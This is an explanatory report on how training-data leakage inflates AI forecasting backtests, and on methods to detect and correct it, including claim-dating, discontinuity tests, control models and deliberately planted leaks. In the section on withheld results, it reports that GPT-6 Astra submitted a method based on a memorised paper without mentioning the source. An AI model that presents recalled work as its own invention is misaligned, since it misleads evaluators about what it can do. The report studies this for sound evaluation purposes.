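A live evaluation can't protect an agent from false information, such as the fake web pages that agents trusted in FutureX's tests. A fake report of a result can make an agent confident in the wrong answer, though it isn't a leak, because the result doesn't exist yet. Arguably the score should reflect this, since the agent will encounter the same web when people use it. But a fake page could also mislead software that searches the web to resolve the question. Paleka and colleagues report an error rate of 1% to 5%, from all causes, for one AI system that resolved questions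 this way.

A live evaluation also does not stop a system from copying human forecasts or benefiting from familiarity with the data source. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) tested time-series forecasting models using only data from after the models' release, so they could not have memorised the answers. The models' largest gain over traditional statistical methods, a 28% lower error, was on weekly visits to Wikipedia pages. Wikipedia traffic makes up most of the training data for TimesFM, one of the models tested.

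TimesFM models also outperformed a rival family, Chronos, by a much wider margin on Wikipedia traffic than on other series. Both families forecast the same series, so easy questions can't explain the wider margin. Familiarity with a subject is a legitimate advantage, but the score may not carry over to unfamiliar data. ForecastBench's dataset questions could have a similar limitation, because they come from the same few public databases every round.

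### How a withheld result expires

Once a result becomes public, newer models can learn it in training. This happened during a test of whether AI agents can invent new methods for training language models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compared the agents' inventions with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a human-written paper. In SDPO, a model learns from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access. Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, and Fable 5's method produced none.

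Before Epoch AI had finished its write-up, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Fable 5.1. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of having memorised it. Astra searched the code it was given for "SDPO" and submitted a method based on a partial version of SDPO, without mentioning the source. It got the highest score, but Owen and Bye attribute most of that to memory. Comparing Sol's score with Astra's would therefore overstate how much AI had improved at inventing methods. Neither newer model matched SDPO even with this advantage, so carrying out a known idea was evidently difficult too, and the test still measured how well the models could do it.

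Even Sol may have seen the result before it was tested. The SDPO paper appeared in January 2026, before the training cutoff of 16 February that Jozefiak lists for Sol. Owen and Bye treat the paper as unseen, and Sol may well have known nothing useful about it, since training data contains little of the newest material. But Sol's low score doesn't settle whether it knew the method, because models that did know it also fell short.

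Later cutoffs also leave evaluators with fewer usable questions. Chi and colleagues' percentages imply that their cutoff rule left 118 of 120 questions for GPT-4o (October 2023 cutoff) but only 55 for GPT-5.4 (August 2025 cutoff). With so few questions, the margin of error on GPT-5.4's accuracy is about 13 percentage points either way. Paleka and colleagues warn that the usable period is shrinking because developers release models more often and with more recent cutoffs. If developers start updating models continuously, backtests may become impossible.

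### Frozen document collections

To avoid the problems with date filters, evaluators can save web pages before the questions resolve and let agents search only the saved copies. FutureSearch did this in its 2025 benchmark, Bench to the Future. El Lahib and colleagues write that the benchmark sends an agent's query to Google but returns only results that are in the saved collection. The agent can't see edits made after a page was saved, whatever date the page carries. But FutureSearch acknowledges that Google still ranks the results by today's standards.

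Evaluators can avoid Google's ranking by running their own search tool. *FutureSim* (2026) gives agents a fixed archive of 7.36 million news articles and releases new ones each simulated day. The team chose the archive after finding errors in a search service's date filter. But if the search tool uses a recent language model to match queries with articles, the matches may reflect associations the model learned from later text. Paleka and colleagues suggest matching keywords or using an older model, though either could make the search much less useful.

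Frozen collections are also smaller than the web, and *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* argues that their coverage no longer matches what agents use in practice, so a good score may not carry over. The collections also need regular replacement, because newer models require newer questions and documents. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) automates the writing and resolution of new questions, and combines a saved archive with live search results screened for later information. Search improved the Brier scores of all eight agents tested, but any leaks that survived the screening would have improved the scores too.

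Ma and colleagues tested a screening method in which a second AI model reads each search result's title, address, date and text, and removes the result if it appears to contain later information. This model never sees the question, so it can't favour results that support the right answer. In an audit of 10,000 results that passed the screening, 137 (1.37%) still contained later facts.

That rate is low for a single result, but an agent reads several. Each attempt at a question allows up to 20 results. In a related experiment, the screening kept about 42% of results, which would leave roughly eight of 20. If leaks were spread evenly, about one attempt in ten would include at least one. Many of these leaks may not have revealed the answer.

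Screening also removes legitimate evidence, such as published schedules of future events. Paleka and colleagues describe how it could make a system's score too good even when nothing leaks. Suppose a newspaper wrongly predicted an election result and later updated the article with the true one. Screening removes the updated page, so the system never sees the wrong prediction, which might have misled it at the time.

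### A margin after the cutoff

Evaluators can protect against inaccurate training cutoffs by using only questions that open a few months after the stated cutoff. Paleka and colleagues consider this prudent but note that a model's release date is a stricter limit. A model can't have trained on events after its release unless the developer updates it, though a system prompt can still add newer facts.

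For some models, the two rules now give almost the same start date. Claude Opus 5 has a stated cutoff of May 2026, and Anthropic released it on 24 July. A three-month margin would end in August, after the release, so evaluators would do better to start from the release date. By early December, they would have only about four months of events. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi accepted a similar limit by starting their test in January 2026, after the release of every model. They could check only eight months of forecasts for monthly Wikipedia traffic instead of the usual 18.

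### Models trained only on text up to a date

The first section's backtest of the Soviet Union's collapse would need a model trained only on text written before the collapse. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) cites two projects that divided training text by date.

Training a model only on text from before a chosen date is the most direct way to keep later answers out of its memory. But evaluators would need a separate model for each date and accurate dates for an enormous amount of text. The dating errors that let later text past search filters could also let it into the training data. Even a successful test would mainly show how well that particular model forecasts. A commercial model trained on much more text might do better or worse, so date-limited models are more useful for studying forecasting methods than for grading commercial products.

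### Checking the date of each claim

Zhang and colleagues try to control leakage in existing models with a system called TimeSPEC. The model first searches with a date filter and drafts a forecast, giving its reasons. TimeSPEC divides the reasons into single claims and checks when each became public. If any are too recent, the model searches again and writes a new draft, which TimeSPEC also checks. The model then makes its final forecast using only the question and the claims that passed.

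To measure leakage, the researchers estimate how much each claim affects the forecast by giving the model different combinations of claims. They then calculate

Leakage = Σ |φᵢ| ℓᵢ ÷ Σ |φᵢ|

where φᵢ is the influence of claim i, and ℓᵢ is 1 if the claim became public after the as-of date and 0 if it did not. If three claims have influences of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, and only the second is too recent, the leakage is 0.03 ÷ 0.10, or 30%.

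The table compares TimeSPEC with ordinary date-filtered search on 1,942 Autocast questions that had resolved before all three models' cutoffs. Lower is better throughout.

| Model | Leakage with date filter | Leakage with TimeSPEC | Brier score with date filter | Brier score with TimeSPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 13.1% | 1.8% | 0.146 | 0.161 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 8.9% | 1.0% | 0.122 | 0.126 |
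| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.8% | 0.158 | 0.161 |

TimeSPEC removed most of the measured leakage and made the forecasts slightly less accurate. Some of the lost accuracy probably came from the leaks, but some may have come from legitimate evidence that it also rejected. For example, TimeSPEC treats a claim dated only "2023" as if it became public on 31 December, so it could reject a fact that was known in March.

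The main weakness is that a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. A model that remembers who won an election can select old polls that favoured the winner. Every claim would pass the check, even though the model chose the polls because it remembered the result. The model that makes the final forecast also still has that memory, even when it is told to use only approved claims. Without search, the measured leakage was only 1.0% to 5.2%, even though all the outcomes predated the cutoffs. Either the models rarely relied on memory, or they relied on it more often and their stated reasons didn't show it.

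TimeSPEC is therefore more convincing as a check on search results. The models could not have remembered the answers to 827 ForecastBench questions, which resolved after all three cutoffs. On these questions, leakage was 16.7% to 18.5% with date-filtered search and 2.7% to 4.2% with TimeSPEC.

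## Measuring and correcting leakage in backtests

TimeSPEC checks only a model's stated reasons, so evaluators also look for leakage in the model's scores. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026), Zhang and Stadie, who also worked on TimeSPEC, showed that the usual method can flag leakage where there is none, and they tested two alternatives.

### The before-and-after check

Evaluators usually compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. If the model does worse on the later questions, they suspect it memorised some of the earlier answers. For example, *AntiLeakBench* (2024), which builds its test from recently updated facts, found that models commonly did worse after their cutoffs and took this as a sign of likely contamination.

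Zhang and Stadie tried the check on questions whose answers the models could not have memorised. They collected 1,646 market questions from ForecastBench's archive, all resolved between July 2024 and July 2026, and asked five leading models for a probability on each. For each model, they kept only the questions that resolved at least 30 days after its cutoff, and split these into an earlier and a later half. To allow for the questions' difficulty, they scored each forecast by subtracting its Brier score from the market's, so higher is better.

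Four of the five models (GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5) did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. These gaps are more than twice the superforecasters' lead over GPT-4.5 on ForecastBench in October 2025. MiniMax-M3 passed with a gap of 0.017, but because of its late cutoff, its questions covered only about five months. When the researchers used the same five months for every model, none of the gaps was significant. The size of the gap therefore depended on the period the questions covered.

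Zhang and Stadie attribute this to a model's knowledge becoming outdated as events move further past its cutoff. Gradual changes in the questions could also have contributed. Either way, an evaluator who relied on the check would have wrongly suspected four models of memorising the answers.

The lack of a drop in accuracy after a model's training cutoff is also weak evidence. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write 1,643 questions from maths and physics papers. Eight models did 2.2 percentage points better, on average, on questions from papers that appeared after their cutoffs. But when the models had to fill in words removed from the abstracts of such papers, they usually did worse on papers from after their cutoffs, by up to about five points. Model-written questions can therefore fail to reveal that a model was trained on the documents they came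 from.

### Skill, recent knowledge and leakage

A backtest score combines a model's forecasting skill, its legitimate knowledge of recent events and any leakage. A model whose training data end in January 2026 can use January's polls to forecast a February election. For a November election, those polls are ten months old, so the model will probably do worse, although it has memorised neither result.

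Zhang and Stadie write the measured Brier score as

m = m₀ − L

where m₀ is the score the model would have had without leakage, and L is the improvement from leakage. A backtest measures only m. If a model scores 0.15 before its cutoff and 0.20 after it, it may have no leakage and simply know less about recent events. Or its honest score may be 0.20 in both periods, with leakage improving the earlier one by 0.05. The scores would be the same in both cases.

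The researchers proved that if leakage can only help a model, its average effect B can be anywhere in the range

0 ≤ B ≤ 1 − m

where m is now the average Brier score before the cutoff. For a score of 0.15, B could be anything from 0 to 0.85. The top of the range describes a model that, without leakage, would be certain and wrong about everything. Every value in the range fits the data equally well, and adding questions measures m more precisely without narrowing the range.

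An evaluator could reasonably assume that the model would do no worse than always answering 50%, which scores 0.25. This assumption would lower the upper limit in this example to 0.10, but it comes from outside the backtest. The theorem shows that evaluators need some outside information of this kind.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, proved that nobody can recover a model's forecasting ability from its answers about outcomes it saw in training. Telling the model to ignore later information doesn't solve this. The researchers told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010, then asked whether US economic growth would exceed 2.5% in a given quarter. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for quarters after. For quarters after its actual training cutoff of October 2023, it was right only 40% of the time, though few were available to test.

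### How a partial memory improves the Brier score

A model may remember an outcome only vaguely. Zhang and Stadie represent this by moving its honest forecast h a fraction w of the way towards the outcome y (1 or 0):

p = (1 − w)h + wy

Subtracting y from both sides gives p − y = (1 − w)(h − y), so the memory reduces the forecast's error by the fraction w. Squaring both sides gives the Brier score:

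(p − y)² = (1 − w)²(h − y)²

The improvement from leakage is the honest score minus this one:

L = (h − y)² × [1 − (1 − w)²] = (h − y)² × w(2 − w)

A memory of strength w therefore lowers the Brier score by a fraction w(2 − w) of its honest value. The table shows the effect when the honest forecast is 0.4 and the event happens.

| Strength of memory (w) | Forecast | Brier score | Reduction in the score |
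|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 19% |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

With w = 0.5, the forecast moves only halfway to the truth, but the Brier score falls from 0.36 to 0.09. Evaluators can't dismiss leakage just because a model seems unsure of what happened.

Leakage also matters more when the honest forecast would have been poor. For an event that happens, even a perfect memory improves the score of an honest 0.9 forecast by only 0.01, while a memory of strength 0.5 improves the score of an honest 0.1 forecast by about 0.61.

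The formula assumes that memory moves the forecast toward the true outcome, so it doesn't cover a model that remembers a false report. It also assumes that the score uses squared error. On a coding test scored by the share of problems solved, a model that would solve a share s without memory gains w(1 − s) from a memory of strength w. A half-strength memory therefore provides half of the possible gain, compared with three-quarters under squared error.

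### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

One way to separate leakage from recent knowledge is to look closely at the cutoff itself. A model's legitimate knowledge should become outdated gradually, but it can't have memorised outcomes from after its training data end. A sudden worsening of its scores at the cutoff therefore suggests leakage. Statisticians call this method regression discontinuity. The estimate is

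J = m(just after the cutoff) − m(just before the cutoff)

Suppose a model's Brier score without leakage would rise steadily from 0.16 to 0.18 over the 180 days centered on its cutoff, and leakage improves every score before the cutoff by 0.05. The model would score 0.12 just before the cutoff and 0.17 just after it, and the difference correctly measures the leakage effect as 0.05. Comparing the average scores for the 90 days on each side would give 0.06, because the model's knowledge also became less current over that period.

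The method assumes that nothing else changes suddenly at the cutoff. If a forecasting platform starts posting harder questions that month, the estimate will include the effect of the new questions. Using the wrong cutoff date can also hide the jump.

Even with the right cutoff date, the jump may be too small, because training data contain little about the last few weeks before the cutoff. Some events just after the cutoff, such as an election with decisive polls, may also have been nearly certain beforehand, so the model can forecast them well without leakage.

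The jump also measures leakage only near the cutoff, and a model may remember older events better. To correct a whole backtest, evaluators would have to fit a curve to the scores after the cutoff and extend it backwards. Zhang and Stadie tried this for a version of GPT-4o on a coding benchmark. The correction ranged from −17.5 to +10.2 percentage points depending on the curve and the period they used, so they did not apply it.

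### Comparing with a clean model

Evaluators can also subtract the change in the scores of a control model that has memorised none of the answers. This is difference-in-differences, the method Hua used to study the suspension of Claude Fable 5. The numbers below are hypothetical Brier scores on the same questions.

| | Before the tested model's cutoff | After it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 0.14 | 0.20 | +0.06 |
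| Clean control | 0.19 | 0.21 | +0.02 |

The estimated leakage is 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04. Evaluators would add this to the tested model's earlier score, giving a corrected Brier score of 0.18. The control can be a worse forecaster overall, because the estimate uses only the changes in score.

The correction is valid if the control has no leakage and if, without leakage, both models' scores would have changed by the same amount. It is hard to meet both conditions. An older model is more likely to be free of leakage, but its knowledge became outdated earlier, so its scores may follow a different pattern. The method overstates leakage if the control's scores would change less than the tested model's, and understates it if they would change more. Evaluators can compare the two models' trends on questions that are new to both, but they can't observe what the tested model's earlier scores would have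 been without leakage.

### Asking a model what it remembers

A more direct test asks for the outcome without supplying any evidence. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B a company's name, its stock ticker and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model could answer "up", "down" or "unknown". They added the probabilities it gave to "up" and "down" to measure how strongly it seemed to have memorized the outcome.

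Kodak's shares soared on 29 July 2020, the day after the company announced a large US government loan. Given only the name, ticker and date, the model put the probability of "up" at about 99.99%. Across the whole sample, the average probability it gave to "up" and "down" combined fell almost to zero in the year after its cutoff of December 2023.

The model's forecasts from news headlines were also better on days it seemed to remember. This relationship disappeared after the cutoff, as Gao and colleagues expected. Its disappearance is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model remembered almost nothing from that period, which left little variation to study.

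The method can detect leakage but doesn't estimate how much to correct a score. A model that answers "unknown" may still remember the outcome under a different wording of the question, so Lopez-Lira and colleagues treat any memory a test finds as the least the model remembers.

### Planting leaks on purpose

Researchers need a model whose leakage they know to check whether a method measures leakage correctly. *Hubble* (2025) provides pairs of models for studying memorisation. In each pair, one model trained on text containing copies of test questions with their answers, and the other on the same text without them. Zhang and Stadie used the published scores of one pair to calculate how much the copies raised accuracy.

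| Copies of each question in the training text | Increase in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 7.5 |
| 16 | 20.7 |
| 64 | 38.0 |
| 256 | 40.3 |

Those tests had no forecasts or dates, so Zhang and Stadie created their own leak. They further trained two copies of Qwen3.5-35B on the same general text and on invented news articles about 988 ForecastBench questions. The articles for one model stated the real outcomes, while those for the other covered the same subjects without the outcomes. They randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies of its article, and treated April 2026 as the cutoff.

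A single article that revealed the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 articles by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. Questions without articles showed no significant difference. Even one article could therefore matter when comparing leading forecasters.

The w(2 − w) formula was partly successful at predicting leakage. Zhang and Stadie divided the questions into fifths by how badly the clean copy had forecast them. With 64 articles, leakage improved the score by 0.010 on the easiest fifth and 0.128 on the hardest. The formula used one value of w for all the questions, and its predictions for 16 and 64 articles were within the 95% interval in seven of ten cases. It greatly overestimated leakage on the hardest questions because the model's memory had less influence there.

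Sorting questions by the clean copy's errors may also have exaggerated the pattern. Some questions ended up in the hardest group because that copy happened to do badly on them, and the other copy would probably have done better on them even without a leak. When the researchers instead sorted the questions by how uncertain the market had been beforehand, the improvements with 64 articles were 0.068 for the most certain third, 0.068 for the middle third and 0.053 for the least certain third. Evaluators therefore can't assume that most leakage will be on questions that looked difficult in advance.

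The jump method found the planted leak at the right date. The jump was 0.052 in the copy with the outcomes and 0.012 in the clean copy. But across all questions that had articles or were in the zero-article group, the outcomes improved the score by only 0.024 on average, so correcting by the full jump would have removed about twice the real benefit.

Part of the excess came from a side effect of the articles. Because 83% of the planted outcomes were No, the forecasts of the copy exposed to the articles shifted toward No on all questions. This did little harm before the cutoff, when fewer than one in five questions resolved as Yes. After the cutoff, more than a third resolved as Yes, and the shift worsened the Brier score by 0.028. The jump includes this harm as well as the benefit from the articles before the cutoff.

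The simple before-and-after check would also have identified the leak here, since it gave a gap of 0.053 for the copy with the outcomes and 0.001 for the clean one. The experiment therefore shows that the jump method can detect a leak, but not that it outperforms the simple check when recent knowledge has a large effect. Simulations provide better evidence of that, because the estimated jump was close to zero for simulated forecasters whose skill declined smoothly and who had no leakage.

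### What the methods found in commercial models

Zhang and Stadie first tested older models on LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems on which earlier studies had reported contamination. Compared with control models, GPT-4o's success rate dropped by 9.0 percentage points at its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model had a significant drop at any other cutoff date tested. GPT-4o's result held up when the researchers allowed for the problems' difficulty, but Claude's became borderline.

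One study used forecasting questions to compare DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 with two control models that had later cutoffs. None of the four had a significant jump at its own cutoff. However, the control models could have memorised many of the same outcomes, in which case subtracting their leakage would have hidden some of the leakage in the models under test.

ForecastBench's archive provided a cleaner control for GPT-5.5 because it contains forecasts that GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1 made before the outcomes were known. Compared with those forecasts, GPT-5.5's scores worsened by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, with a 95% interval from 0.057 to 0.124. This is the only leakage the study detected in a commercial model's forecasts.

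The estimate uses only 60 questions from before the cutoff. The method also produced significant jumps at some dates with no cutoff, but none was larger than 0.048, so GPT-5.5's jump of 0.078 is less likely to be a false alarm. However, the planted leak showed that a jump can be much larger than the average benefit from memorised answers, so evaluators shouldn't correct GPT-5.5's Brier score by simply adding 0.078.

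Zhang and Stadie also used GPT-5 as a clean control for five models, because its training data ended in September 2024, before any of these questions resolved. They divided the questions at July 2025. A positive gap means a model did better on the earlier questions, and the last column gives the smallest effect the test had an 80% chance of detecting.

| Model | Simple gap | Gap after subtracting GPT-5's | 95% interval | Detectable effect |
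|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.060 | 0.020 | −0.063 to 0.074 | 0.098 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.024 | −0.016 | −0.058 to 0.010 | 0.047 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.006 | −0.034 | −0.088 to 0.000 | 0.062 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.009 | −0.031 | −0.076 to −0.002 | 0.052 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.039 | 0.000 | −0.039 to 0.026 | 0.046 |

None of the adjusted gaps is significantly positive. The choice of control affected the results. Replacing GPT-5 with the much older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo raised Qwen's estimate from 0.020 to 0.055.

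### What a null result leaves open

These results do not rule out leakage in the five models. The smallest detectable effects range from 0.046 to 0.098, while the superforecasters led GPT-4.5 by 0.020, so leakage large enough to reverse that comparison could easily go unnoticed. Detecting an effect of 0.020 would take roughly 5 to 24 times as many independent questions.

The confidence intervals appear to rule out some smaller effects. Kimi's ends at 0.010. But the intervals are informative only if GPT-5 is a suitable control, and it may not be. Judging from the table, GPT-5's scores worsened by about 0.040 between the two periods, although it could not have memorised any of the answers. If its knowledge became outdated faster than the other models' did, subtracting its whole decline would hide leakage. The negative results for DeepSeek and GLM fit this explanation, since leaked answers should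 not make a model's earlier scores worse.

Zhang and Stadie checked for such a mismatch by comparing the models' trends on questions too recent for either to have memorised. For DeepSeek, GLM and MiniMax, they could not rule out a mismatch large enough to hide leakage of 0.05. For Qwen, the mismatch seemed to be in the opposite direction, which would make leakage look larger than it was.

The comparison would also miss leakage that affected both periods equally. Qwen's developer gives the model's cutoff only as 2026, so the model could have memorised answers from before and after July 2025. If memorisation raised its scores by the same amount in each period, the adjusted gap would be zero.

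Zhang and Stadie recommend using live evaluations where possible and correcting a backtest's overall score only when the control is clean and well matched. Archives of live evaluations can help provide such a control, because a recorded forecast remains free of later information. Evaluators still have to allow for differences between the model that made the forecast and the one they are testing.
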